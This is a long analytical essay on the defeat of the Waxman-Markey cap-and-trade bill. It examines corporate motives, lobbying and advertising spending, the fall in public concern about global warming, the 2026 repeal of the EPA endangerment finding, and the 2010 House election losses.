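Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, challenges the common assumption that companies prefer market-based regulation to no regulation. In a case study of the cap-and-trade fight, he finds that companies worked mainly to preserve the status quo, while joining the coalition to shape a law that might pass anyway.

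Hedging of this kind is consistent with the overlapping memberships and with Parr's remark about being at the table or on the menu. It would also make companies unreliable allies, because a company that supports a bill because it expects the bill to pass has less reason to help when the bill is in trouble, which is when the environmental groups most needed help.

The hedging explanation fits some companies better than others. General Electric expected to sell wind turbines, and DuPont had already cut its carbon emissions by 72 percent since 1990, so a cap would have been less of a burden on it than on a company that had made no cuts. A company can even gain from a regulation that raises its own costs if the regulation raises its competitors' costs by enough.

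Suppose two smelters each make metal for $10 a tonne, and the market price is $100 minus $1 for every tonne they sell between them. Each does best by selling 30 tonnes at $40, for a profit of $900. A carbon cap then raises Smelter A's costs by $3 a tonne and Smelter B's by $9, because B runs on coal power. B cuts its sales to 25 tonnes, the price rises to $44, and A sells 31 tonnes. A's profit rises to $961 and B's falls to $625. In this market, A gains only if B's costs rise more than twice as much as its own. Foreign smelters that paid nothing for carbon could reduce A's gain.

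The aluminum industry split over Waxman-Markey. Alcoa, a founding member of USCAP, supported the bill, while its competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. The Colorado utility Xcel opposed a state requirement for renewable energy in 2004, but then found that the rule hurt its competitors' older gas plants more than its own business. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter requirement.

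Lobbying records show a similar pattern nationally. Companies were significantly more likely to lobby for Waxman-Markey if their competitors' locations suggested they would face high costs under a cap. Location is only a rough guide to these costs, but the stock market gives some support. After the House vote, manufacturers' shares on average did worse than the wider market's movements would have predicted, though a minority did better. Other news could easily have caused any one company's gains.

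State law may also help explain PG&E's position. *Home state effect* argues that policies in a company's home state can change what it wants from the federal government. California had passed its own climate law in 2006, so PG&E would face carbon limits whether or not Congress acted. A national cap would have imposed similar limits on companies in other states.

A less flattering explanation is that companies wanted the free allowances. *Market responses to global governance*, a study of Europe's carbon market, suggests that some heavy polluters support climate agreements because they expect to weaken the rules at home and profit from them. Jigar Shah, who founded the solar company SunEdison, made the same charge against USCAP. "They were interested in a huge amount of wealth being transferred to their companies," he told Bartosiewicz and Miley. Shah had his own grievance, since USCAP had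 not invited the solar industry. Stavins's figures suggest that industry as a whole would have little more than covered its losses, and ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar evidently expected to do worse.

In *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) studied corporate opposition to climate action by building what they describe as the largest data set of public political activity on either side of the issue in the United States. They found that most corporate opposition came from outside the highest-emitting industries, and they argue that a carbon limit also threatens companies that buy from or sell to heavy emitters.

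Caterpillar was the world's leading maker of construction and mining equipment, so a decline in coal mining would have hurt it even if its own factories emitted little. Free allowances for utilities could not have fully made up for lost sales of mining equipment. USCAP had negotiated mainly with large emitters and companies that would profit from clean energy, but much of the opposition came from companies that, like Caterpillar, were neither.

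These explanations can each be right about different companies. GE and PG&E could expect an advantage, while the oil companies seem more to have been hedging. It is much harder to find a company that kept supporting the bill after deciding its terms were bad for business. Whether or not the companies were sincere, the environmental groups needed a bill that would keep enough of them satisfied through a year and a half of changes.

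### Did business support move a Republican senator?

Republican senators were hostile to USCAP from the beginning. On the day the coalition published the Blueprint, Bob Corker of Tennessee told its chief executives, "You all should be ashamed of yourselves." Alcoa's decades of operating in Tennessee, in a town named after the company, apparently did little to soften his view.

Some members thought they had made a mistake by letting Waxman hold a hearing on the plan the same day. Manik Roy of the Pew Center told Bartosiewicz and Miley that USCAP "lost a lot of our credibility as a bipartisan initiative" by not insisting on a delay. A later hearing might have made the coalition look less Democratic, but it would not have changed the bill's effect on energy prices or the pressure Republicans faced from their own voters.

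Graham came closest to supporting a bill. He was first interested in help for nuclear power, which several utilities also wanted. But it was Kerry who recruited him, and there is no clear case of a company changing a Republican senator's position.

There is slightly more evidence of USCAP's influence in the House. Mike Castle, one of the eight Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey, was the only representative from Delaware, where DuPont has its headquarters. But he was also a longtime moderate who might have voted for the bill anyway. DuPont's support may have helped him to vote yes, but it did not keep him from losing the 2010 Republican Senate primary.

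Business support probably mattered more to Democrats from industrial districts than to Republicans. These Democrats could tell voters that a local utility or manufacturer supported the bill, and they didn't face a Republican primary. Business support was therefore more useful in the House than in the Senate, where the sponsors needed Republican votes.

### The endangerment finding since 2025

The EPA was a weaker threat than companies had feared in 2007. It used the endangerment finding to set vehicle standards under three successive presidents, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. It had less success with power plants. The Obama administration's main plan for regulating them never took effect, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the agency lacked the authority for that approach.

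Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately ordered agencies to review rules that burdened American energy production. The EPA then began working to repeal the finding, and on 12 February 2026 it issued a final rule that revoked it and ended all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Experts cited in The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule* said the repeal could also lead to the removal of limits on power plants and oil and gas facilities.

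The EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to set vehicle standards "for the purpose of addressing global climate change concerns." If the Supreme Court agrees, a future president would need Congress to change the law before issuing a new finding. If the courts instead decide that the agency misread the Act, the finding could return.

Companies had warned that EPA rules would change with each administration, and the repeal supports their warning. Waxman-Markey would have replaced much of the agency's authority with a cap that only Congress could repeal. In 2026, that looks like a better deal for the environmental groups than the bill's critics thought it was in 2009, although a later Congress might have repealed the cap without restoring the EPA's lost powers.

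Seventeen health and environmental organizations, including EDF and NRDC, sued on 18 February. A coalition led by New York, Massachusetts, California and Connecticut followed in March, and eventually included 24 states. In June, health and environmental groups brought another lawsuit over the procedure the EPA had used (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

The federal appeals court in Washington has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but declined to schedule the main written arguments. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the court of delaying so that a Democratic president could reverse the repeal after the 2028 election. But parties to the case had asked to postpone the main arguments until June while the EPA considered a petition to restore the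 finding. By mid-August the court had still not set a schedule, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website that disputes mainstream climate science.

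## Did opponents outspend the environmental groups?

Many environmentalists blamed the bill's defeat on money. Bill McKibben of the climate group 350.org wrote of "the guys with money who pull the strings." Matthew Nisbet, a communication professor at American University, disagreed. In *Climate Shift* (2011), he argued that environmental groups had narrowed the financial gap with their opponents and that the push for cap-and-trade "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history." His claim is hard to test because some companies, like ConocoPhillips, belonged to USCAP but opposed the House bill.

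### Nisbet's count

Nisbet used tax filings and annual reports, mostly for 2009, to compare the national environmental groups working on climate change with 42 conservative think tanks, advocacy groups and industry associations. The environmental groups took in $1.7 billion that year, and their opponents took in $907 million.

Most of that money had nothing to do with the bill, so Nisbet estimated how much each organization spent on climate and energy. Some gave a figure, such as the $45 million that EDF and its lobbying affiliate reported spending on stabilizing the climate. For many others he assumed a percentage: 10 percent for most think tanks and conservation groups, 25 percent for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 50 percent for the American Petroleum Institute and 100 percent for the coal industry's coalition. His estimates totaled $394 million for the environmental groups and $259 million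 for their opponents.

The result depends heavily on a few of these percentages. The Chamber and the Petroleum Institute account for $149 million of the opponents' total. If both spent twice the share that Nisbet assumed, the opponents' total would rise to about $409 million and exceed that of the environmental groups. That would require the Petroleum Institute to have worked only on climate and energy, which is just possible, and the Chamber to have spent half its budget on them, which is harder to believe in a year when 40 percent went to health care.

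The estimates for the environmental groups were no firmer. Thomas Webler, a social scientist, checked the figure of $22 million for the World Wildlife Fund against the group's tax return. After subtracting spending on conservation work, such as protecting elephants in Africa, he found only about $20 million left for all public education. Nisbet's total also includes about $10 million from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which had asked the House to reject the bill.

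Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University and one of Nisbet's paid reviewers, withdrew his name and returned the check, according to Joseph Romm's *A leading expert withdraws his name from Climate Shift report* (Grist, 2011). Romm also noticed that the spending claim became stronger between the body of the report and the press release. The body described "sizable gains in closing the spending gap," the executive summary said that the groups had closed it, and the university's press release, *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011), said that they had an edge. The version Nisbet issued that summer said only that the movement "appears to have narrowed" the gap.

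### Whose lobbying counts?

Organizations that lobby Congress must report how much they spend in total and which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each bill. The records therefore don't directly show how much organizations spent lobbying on Waxman-Markey.

Nisbet added up both sides' full lobbying budgets for 2009. The environmental groups spent $12.8 million, USCAP's companies $152.7 million and other supporters of the bill $64.1 million, for a total of about $229 million. Prominent opponents spent $272 million. He warned that these figures measured each side's capacity for influence, not what it had spent on the bill. Physics Today's *Science and the media* quotes a *Nature* editorial that nonetheless described the $229 million as money the groups had "mobilized" to lobby for environmental issues.

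Brulle called this use of whole corporate budgets an "extremely dubious assumption." General Electric's $26.4 million covered all of its lobbying, on every subject. Nisbet also counted $18.1 million from ConocoPhillips and $2.6 million from Caterpillar as support, although both companies opposed the House bill by the time it passed.

Without the companies, the comparison is $272 million to $12.8 million, or 21 to 1. But this corrects only the environmental groups' total, not the opponents'. More than half of the opponents' total came from the Chamber, whose figure included advertising and extensive work on health care. Romm, whose own think tank had lobbied for the bill, conceded that the ratio was probably inflated. In Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011), he preferred a ratio of 8 to 1 from the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political spending.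 That ratio compared $175 million from the oil and gas industry in 2009 with $22.4 million from environmental groups.

Romm's preferred ratio has the fault he found in Nisbet's. The $175 million covers the oil industry's lobbying on all issues, and about a quarter of it probably came from BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell, all members of USCAP at the time. Bartosiewicz and Miley use figures from the same center that show the widest gap between whole industries and the environmental groups, but these have the same fault. In the two years before Obama's inauguration, electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, while the environmental groups spent about $35 million. The utilities included Duke and PG&E, which helped write the Blueprint.

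### Advertising and campaign money

Opponents had a clearer lead in advertising. Nisbet found that five of them spent $167 million in 2009, including $71 million by the Chamber and $57 million by the Petroleum Institute. Four environmental organizations spent $47.7 million. Much of the Chamber's advertising was about health care, but the other four opponents still outspent the environmental organizations by 2 to 1.

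The environmental side had planned to spend much more. In 2008 Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection announced a three-year, $300 million campaign, but in 2009 it spent only $34 million on advertising. The announcement may have helped the other side, since the coal coalition cited Gore's expected budget when it asked its members for money.

Campaign contributions are the least useful evidence. Nisbet cited data showing that interest groups favoring the House bill had given nearly nine times as much to House members as groups opposing it. A researcher at the political arm of Romm's think tank found that the data left out 15 of the 18 organizations on Nisbet's own list of prominent opponents, including ExxonMobil and Koch Industries. In her recount, opponents had an advantage of nearly 9 to 1 in the 2010 election cycle. Conservative and business groups also outspent environmental groups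 by 10 to 1 on independent campaigning in 2010, but Reid had given up on the bill in July, months before the November election.

### The legal limits on charities

EDF, NRDC and most of the other large environmental groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to them, and in return the groups must limit their lobbying. Nisbet puts the usual ceilings for a national group at $1 million a year for asking legislators to support a particular bill and $250,000 for asking the public to contact legislators about it. Bartosiewicz and Miley describe a vaguer rule, that lobbying may not make up a "substantial" part of a charity's work. In 2009 EDF reported $896,377 in lobbying and NRDC $768,037.

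A charity could spend as much as it liked on advertisements saying the country needed a cap on emissions, but if an advertisement asked viewers to call their senator about the Kerry-Lieberman bill, its cost counted toward the charity's lobbying limit. Charities also could not spend any money to support or oppose a candidate, which Bartosiewicz and Miley consider the most damaging restriction. EDF could tell a senator that the bill was good policy, but it could not use its charitable funds to campaign against him if he voted no.

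Private foundations, which supplied much of the groups' money, cannot earmark grants for lobbying. If a charity plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation can contribute up to $400,000.

Trade associations can lobby without limit. Nisbet estimates that organizations with this freedom accounted for about 85 percent of the opponents' climate and energy spending, or $220 million, and 19 percent of the environmental groups' spending, or about $75 million. Although he estimates that the environmental side spent more overall, opponents outspent it by nearly 3 to 1 in this category.

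The law let the groups get around the limits by setting up affiliates under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. EDF's affiliate spent $11.7 million in 2009. NRDC's affiliate raised only $1.6 million, while NRDC itself raised $99 million. NRDC could legally have lobbied much more, but it would have needed donors willing to give up the deduction.

The last row of the table comes from Bartosiewicz and Miley, and the other rows come from Nisbet's figures. The environmental think tanks are the Center for American Progress and the Bipartisan Policy Center, which Nisbet left out of his main totals.

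| What is counted | Environmental side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, 2009 | $1.7 billion | $907 million |
| Estimated climate and energy spending, 2009 | $394 million | $259 million |
| Part of that spending without charity limits | $75 million | $220 million |
| Think tanks' programs on all issues, 2009 | $49 million | $229 million |
| Advertising on all issues, 2009 | $48 million | $167 million |
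| Lobbying on all issues, with allied companies, 2009 | $229 million | $272 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, without allied companies, 2009 | $13 million | $272 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, by industry, 2007–2008 | $35 million | $492 million |

The environmental groups were richer, but their opponents probably had more money they could use to influence Congress directly. Nisbet was right that the environmental side was no longer a few poor charities facing the whole of industry. But his finding that the two sides spent nearly the same amount on lobbying depends on counting USCAP's companies as committed supporters of the bill, and several were not.

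### Brulle's count of climate lobbying

*The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) later counted only a share of each industry's lobbying budget as climate lobbying. Brulle searched lobbying reports for terms such as "cap and trade," "carbon" and "fuel economy," then multiplied each industry's spending by the share of its reports that contained at least one of them. If utilities spent $150 million in a year and 30 percent of their reports contained one of the terms, he would have counted $45 million as climate lobbying.

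He estimated that organizations spent more than $2 billion on climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016, in 2016 dollars. Annual spending never exceeded $50 million before 2007. It peaked at $362 million in 2009, more than 9 percent of all federal lobbying spending that year, and fell sharply after 2010. Over the whole period, the fossil fuel, utility and transportation industries and the main business associations outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

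The method still has weaknesses. It counts a carmaker lobbying over fuel economy standards as a climate lobbyist, even if the company ignored Waxman-Markey. More importantly, Brulle did not separate spending for climate legislation from spending against it. He warns that companies in the same industry do not all take the same side, and cites research showing that utilities with a lot of gas-fired capacity lobbied for the legislation while coal-heavy ones lobbied against it. The 10-to-1 ratio therefore compares industries, not supporters and opponents. Brulle was less careful in Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*, where he described the increase in 2009 as companies working "to upend legislative efforts."

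### Did the money change the outcome?

The House passed its bill in the year climate lobbying peaked. Companies spend more when a law looks likely, so heavy spending can be a sign that a bill is doing well. Nisbet and Brulle, who agreed on little else, both cite a study of nearly 100 policy issues by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues. It found that the better-funded side was not consistently more likely to win, and that keeping existing policy was much easier than changing it.

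In November 2010, environmentalists defended California's climate law against Proposition 23, a ballot measure to suspend it. They raised at least $25 million to their opponents' $10.6 million and won with 61 percent of the vote. They had more money and were also defending the status quo, so the result cannot show which advantage mattered more.

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), the economists Meng and Rode tried to measure how lobbying affected Waxman-Markey's chances. They first had to work out which companies would gain or lose from the bill. They used share prices and a prediction market, since what companies said may not have been sincere. Traders in that market bought contracts that would pay out if cap-and-trade became law. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 50 cents, traders think the law has roughly a 50 percent chance.

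Suppose the contract rises from 50 to 55 cents and a coal utility's shares fall 0.4 percent relative to the rest of the market. If a 5-point increase in the bill's chances costs shareholders 0.4 percent, going from no chance to certainty would cost them 8 percent, or $800 million for a company worth $10 billion. Other news also moves share prices, so a usable estimate requires many days of trading data.

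Meng and Rode then compared these estimates with lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake spent more, according to Skeptical Science, a climate website. To estimate influence from spending, they used a game-theoretic model, which treats each company's lobbying as a choice that depends on what the others do. Such models usually assume that a company stops spending when another dollar of lobbying would bring an expected benefit of less than a dollar. For the utility that stands to lose $800 million, a final $1 million of lobbying is worthwhile only if it lowers the bill's chances by at least an eighth of a percentage point. Economists can therefore use a company's spending and stakes to infer how much influence it expected its lobbying to have.

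Meng and Rode found that lobbying by those expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by those expected to gain. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by both sides combined lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent. Meng and Rode put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that they valued the law at about $460 billion.

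The estimates do not show that lobbying was the main cause of the bill's defeat. The bill had an estimated 58 percent chance of failing with lobbying and a 45 percent chance without it. If removing the lobbying could only have helped the bill, then, given that it failed, there is a more than three in four chance that it would have failed anyway.

The 13-point estimate also depends on the traders having judged the bill's chances roughly correctly. A 42 percent chance seems high, given that the July 2009 vote count showed supporters 16 senators short. If the bill never had more than a 10 percent chance of passing, lobbying could not have lowered that chance by 13 points.

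The share-price method also works only for companies with publicly traded stock, so it cannot estimate what was at stake for Koch Industries, which is privately owned, or for the Chamber and EDF. And much of the lobbying was about the bill's terms. Spending records don't show whether a refiner asking for more free allowances was trying to kill the bill or make it tolerable.

If losers' lobbying was more effective, matching their opponents' budgets would not have solved the environmental groups' problem. The returns to lobbying also diminished as companies spent more, according to emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. emLab suggests targeting free allowances more precisely at the companies whose opposition they would soften. Waxman had tried a rough version of this with coal-dependent utilities, but each extra allowance for one company would have come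 from another recipient or from the public.

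## Why public concern about global warming fell

Americans grew less worried about global warming while Congress was considering a cap. The share who told Gallup they worried about it "a great deal" rose from 28 percent in 2003 to 41 percent in March 2007. It fell back to 28 percent by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, and to a low of 25 percent in 2011.

The 2007 figure was unusually high, so some decline was likely anyway. Gallup (2008) found no consistent upward trend in worry over the previous two decades. Gallup's *In U.S., Concerns About Global Warming Stable at Lower Levels* (2011) also counts people who worried "a fair amount." By that measure, worry fell from 66 percent in 2008 to 51 percent in 2011, but it had fallen further between 2000 and 2004, from 72 percent to 51, as Gallup reported a year later. Worry later recovered, and in March 2017, 45 percent of Americans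 worried a great deal, according to International Business Times.

### When the fall began

In several polls, the Pew Research Center asked people whether there was "solid evidence" that the Earth had been getting warmer. The table shows the percentage who said yes, as reported in Pew's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009).

| Group | January 2007 | April 2008 | October 2009 |
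|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 71% | 57% |
| Republicans | 62% | 49% | 35% |
| Independents | 78% | 75% | 53% |
| Democrats | 86% | 83% | 75% |

About half of the decline among Republicans had happened by April 2008. The recession had begun four months earlier, unemployment was still about 5 percent, and Waxman and Markey would not release their first draft for almost another year, so neither the recession nor the bill can explain much of that early decline. Independents barely shifted before April 2008, then dropped 22 points over the next eighteen months.

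Among the public as a whole, the date when concern began to fall depends on the survey question. Jones and Saad (2011), in *Gallup Poll Social Series*, report that the share of Americans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose only from 33 to 35 percent between 2007 and 2008, then jumped to 41 percent in 2009 and 48 percent in 2010. The share who thought its effects had already begun peaked at 61 percent in March 2008 and was 53 percent a year later. Public doubt therefore grew mainly during the recession, although worry had peaked before it.

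Some of the early decline among Republicans may reflect a change in who identified as Republican. Pew surveyed different people each time, so if moderates stopped calling themselves Republicans after 2007, the remaining Republicans would have looked more skeptical even if nobody's views had changed.

Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher at Stanford, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2010 that the wording of the poll questions exaggerated the decline. Pew's question began "From what you've read and heard," and one of Gallup's began "Thinking about what is said in the news." Someone who still believes the planet is warming, but has just read that scientists hid some data, could truthfully tell Pew that the evidence they have read about isn't solid. Krosnick's own surveys asked people what they thought had probably happened to the Earth's temperature. The share who believed it had been rising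 fell from 84 percent in 2007 to 74 percent in 2010, half the drop Pew found.

Gallup's editor in chief, Frank Newport, published a critique two days later. Krosnick was probably right about the size of the drop in belief. But Krosnick's objection doesn't apply to Gallup's question about personal worry, which didn't mention the news. Worry fell 16 points in four years.

### The recession

People who fear losing their jobs have less attention for a slow problem and more reason to doubt that it requires an expensive solution. The economists Kahn and Kotchen tested this in 2010 with weekly Google search data from January 2004 to February 2010. They found that people searched less for "global warming" when unemployment rose in their state. In surveys, people in those states also became less likely to think that warming was happening.

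Comparing states helps separate the effect of the recession from that of national events. Suppose unemployment rises by seven points in one state and two in another, and searches about global warming fall by 30 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second. A television network or a bill in Congress reaches both states, so it could explain a 20 percent drop in each, but probably not the extra 10 points in the first. The comparison cannot show how much of the shared 20 percent drop was also due to the recession. Searches also measure attention better than belief, because skeptics and worried people use the same search terms.

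*Declining public concern about climate change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) found that concern fell as much in Europe as in the United States between April 2008 and September 2009. Europeans had the same recession but no Waxman-Markey bill and very few Fox News viewers, so the similar decline is probably the best evidence that the economy mattered a good deal.

The political scientist Frederick Mayer had argued instead that other countries went through the recession without a comparable change in opinion. The European data contradict him for those eighteen months, but they are not evidence about 2007, when Republicans were already changing their minds.

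### Cues from party leaders

Most people cannot check climate science for themselves, so they may take their opinions from politicians they trust. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) compared this explanation with several others. It combined 74 surveys of 84,086 people in total into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010.

The researchers built an index that compares each poll question only with its own earlier results, because pollsters ask different questions and their answers cannot simply be averaged. If one question falls from 40 percent to 36 and another from 70 to 63, both have fallen by a tenth, and so has the index. This let the researchers follow changes over months in which no single pollster had asked the same question twice.

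They then tested which factors rose and fell with the index. Cues from politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Concern fell when Republicans in Congress voted against environmental bills and rose when Democrats spoke about the threat. Extreme weather had no effect, and publicizing scientific findings had very little. Media coverage affected concern, but it mostly followed the politicians and the economy. Skocpol adds that rising war casualties reduced concern slightly. She also calls the economy's effect modest, although the paper's abstract ranks it alongside the politicians' cues.

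These results are less certain than they sound. Concern in one quarter is usually close to concern in the quarter before, and when the researchers added the previous quarter's index to their model, no other factor had a statistically significant effect. They left that index out, citing statistical arguments that including such a variable can hide real effects. This choice is defensible, but the ranking of causes depends on it.

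The study also covered only 36 quarters, and politicians may follow public opinion as well as shape it. A Republican congressman, for example, may vote against an environmental bill because his voters have already become skeptical. The result for weather looks firmer, because Carmichael and two co-authors (2017) later studied Democrats and Republicans separately and found that extreme weather did not raise concern in either party.

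### What television viewers heard

Mayer (2012), in *Stories of Climate Change*, looked to television news to explain why concern fell. He searched ten years of transcripts from ABC, CNN, MSNBC and Fox for words typical of six kinds of story, including one that warned of environmental disaster and another that presented global warming as a hoax.

In 2007, Fox ran more than five times as many hoax stories as the year before. The number of hoax stories for each disaster story rose from 0.42 to 1.3, then to 1.7 in 2009. Mayer traces the change to February 2007. On February 2, the UN's panel of climate scientists published its strongest report yet, and Fox's evening news covered it straightforwardly. Within days, Fox's guests were calling climate science a religion of the left, and its hosts spent much of the month mocking Al Gore, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Academy Awards.

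The date fits the Republican decline, which Pew's surveys show happened between January 2007 and April 2008. Skocpol thinks Fox's executives may have set out to stop Republican voters from joining a growing consensus. The transcripts show what Fox broadcast, but not why. They also can't show whether Fox persuaded its viewers or gave them what they already wanted. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Mayer wrote only that the stories "may well have been" directly related to Republicans' loss of concern.

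A keyword search also counts stories that repeat a claim to attack it. By this measure, MSNBC had three hoax stories for every disaster story in 2009, a higher ratio than Fox's, because its liberal hosts kept quoting the skeptics they were denouncing. CNN's coverage also complicates the timing, because its hoax stories quadrupled in 2006, when it ran more of them than Fox did.

Fox News is a poor explanation for the drop in concern among independents, which came later. Many of them may have heard less about the problem. In 2009, the year the House passed a cap-and-trade bill, ABC ran only about a quarter as many disaster stories as in 2007, and CBS ran 5, down from 89. The drop in coverage fits the timing of the independents' decline about as well as the recession does, and national polls alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

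### The leaked emails

In November 2009 someone published more than a thousand private emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Skeptics claimed the emails showed researchers hiding evidence and suppressing criticism. Several inquiries later found no fabricated data, though some criticized the scientists for being too secretive.

The leak of climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia came just before the Copenhagen climate summit and dominated much of the summit's coverage. CNN began its first day of summit coverage with a live report from the university, and nearly every story it ran that day linked the summit to the emails. ABC called the affair "an inconvenient scandal."

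The emails cannot explain the drop in Pew's figures, because Pew finished its survey in early October, more than a month before the leak. They may have added to the decline that winter. The share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in global warming was 65 percent in March 2008 and 52 percent in March 2010, according to Jones and Saad. But Gallup didn't ask that question in 2009, so some or all of the change could have happened before the leak.

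Anthony Leiserowitz and co-authors surveyed Americans soon after the leak and concluded that it had reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists. Trust fell mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, many of whom were probably skeptical already. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

A later study by William Anderegg found that public interest in climate change was falling but the scandal had not affected the trend. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*, Myron Ebell, who ran the institute's campaign against climate regulation, gave a different explanation, saying that "alarmists" had exaggerated and people had seen through it. Some people surely reacted this way, but it is hard to see why Republicans would have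 noticed the exaggeration in 2007 and independents only after the economy collapsed.

### How many people knew what cap-and-trade was

Many people who doubted the evidence for global warming still supported a limit on emissions. In an October 2009 Pew survey, half of respondents favored limiting carbon emissions and making companies pay for them, even if energy prices rose, while 39 percent were opposed. Among those who saw no solid evidence of warming, 31 percent were in favor.

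This support was broad but not strong. At the start of 2009, the public had ranked global warming last among 20 priorities for the president and Congress. Even Democrats put it sixteenth.

Few people knew much about the policy, either. When Pew asked about cap-and-trade by name, 55 percent had heard nothing about it, 30 percent had heard a little and 14 percent had heard a lot. Asked to pick its subject from four options, only 23 percent chose energy and the environment. Another 29 percent chose health care, banking or unemployment, and the rest were unsure.

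Some of the correct answers must have been guesses. If everyone who answered wrongly was guessing, and guessers were equally likely to choose each subject, about 10 percent of the public would have guessed correctly. That would leave around 13 percent who knew the answer, close to the share who said they had heard a lot.

People who had heard a lot about cap-and-trade opposed limits on emissions by 64 percent to 32. About 9 percent of Americans were therefore familiar with the policy and against it, while 4 or 5 percent were familiar with it and in favor. Conservatives were more likely to have heard of the policy to begin with, so learning about it did not necessarily turn people against it. But senators were more likely to hear from constituents who knew about the bill, most of whom disliked it.

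### Whether national opinion moved any senator

National averages included many people whose senators already supported a cap. People in the Pacific states favored limits on emissions by 62 percent to 30, and people in the Northeast favored them by 56 to 33. The Midwest, which several undecided Democratic senators represented, was split 44 to 43, and in the Mountain West slightly more people opposed limits than favored them. The share of people around the Great Lakes who believed there was solid evidence of warming had also fallen by 20 points since April 2008. These regional samples were small, but a Democrat from Ohio or Indiana could reasonably have concluded that voting for a cap had become riskier.

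Republican senators had even less reason to follow the national average. Moderate and liberal Republicans favored limits by 51 percent to 32, but only 4 percent of them had heard a lot about cap-and-trade. Conservative Republicans opposed limits by 60 percent to 29, and 28 percent of them had heard a lot about cap-and-trade. Conservatives therefore made up more than nine in ten of the Republicans in Pew's sample who had heard a lot about it. They were also the most likely to vote in a primary, and they had been hearing about a large new energy tax since the spring.

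The Breakthrough Institute similarly argues that Republicans in Congress can vote against most climate policies because they are increasingly insulated from majority opinion. McCain seems to fit this description. He withdrew from the planned bill in February 2009, with a primary challenger already in view, which suggests that he was worried about Arizona's Republican voters. Skocpol dates his retreat to 2007, when his score from the League of Conservation Voters fell below those of his party's leaders. That score is weaker evidence, because the League counts a missed vote as a vote against the environment and McCain missed many votes while running for president.

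No senator clearly gave up on the bill because national concern had fallen, and climate legislation had lacked 60 votes even when concern was higher. In June 2008, when 71 percent of Americans still saw solid evidence of warming, only about 45 senators were prepared to pass the Lieberman-Warner bill. In July 2009, 44 were likely to support a climate bill, though Democrats had gained seats in between, which may have hidden some loss of support.

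## Did the vote cost House Democrats their seats?

House Democrats had taken a politically difficult vote for a bill that died in the Senate, and in November 2010 they lost a net 63 seats, the most any party had lost in a midterm since 1938. Mooney (2010), in *Refuting A Big Election Lie*, cites Politico's report that nearly thirty supporters of Waxman-Markey had lost their seats. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cap-and-Trade Hurts Democrats* (2010), Myron Ebell called the election a repudiation of cap-and-trade.

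### The raw loss rates

Environmental groups replied that Democrats who voted against the bill had done worse than those who voted for it. Earthjustice's *Election* gives NRDC's early count of Democrats who ran again. Of the 195 who had voted yes, 162 won or were ahead, so 17 percent had lost or were behind. Of the 36 who had voted no, 21, or 58 percent, had lost or were behind. Grist (2010) also counted seats that Republicans took after a Democrat retired, and found losses of 19 percent for yes voters and 64 percent for no voters.

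Members from conservative districts had more reason to vote no and were also more likely to lose, however they voted. That is more likely to explain these numbers than the idea that voting for the bill protected Democrats. Time noted that most of the Democrats who voted no and lost were Blue Dogs, a caucus of conservative Democrats that lost half its members that year.

The totals are compatible with a real penalty for voting yes. Suppose 155 of the 195 yes voters held fairly safe seats and 3 of them lost, while the other 40 represented conservative districts and 30 of them lost. Suppose also that all 36 no voters represented conservative districts. These invented numbers match NRDC's totals, but in the conservative districts 75 percent of yes voters lost, compared with 58 percent of no voters.

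The health care vote is a real example of the same problem. Smart Politics (2010) found that 82 percent of the Democrats who voted for the health care law won reelection, compared with 43 percent of those who voted against it. But in districts that John McCain had carried in 2008, 2 of the 18 Democrats who voted yes won, compared with 9 of the 23 who voted no.

An article for the Hoover Institution combines the health care and cap-and-trade votes. In districts McCain won, 8 of the 15 Democrats who voted against both bills kept their seats, compared with 3 of the 16 who voted for only one and none of the 7 who voted for both. This is a fairer comparison, though the groups are small and it doesn't account for McCain's margin in each district.

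### Estimates that adjust for the district

Several researchers tried to do better by predicting each Democrat's vote share from how the district had voted before, then checking whether Democrats who voted yes fell further below their predictions than those who voted no. If those who voted yes finished an average of 4 points below their predictions and those who voted no finished an average of 1 point below theirs, the estimated penalty is 3 points.

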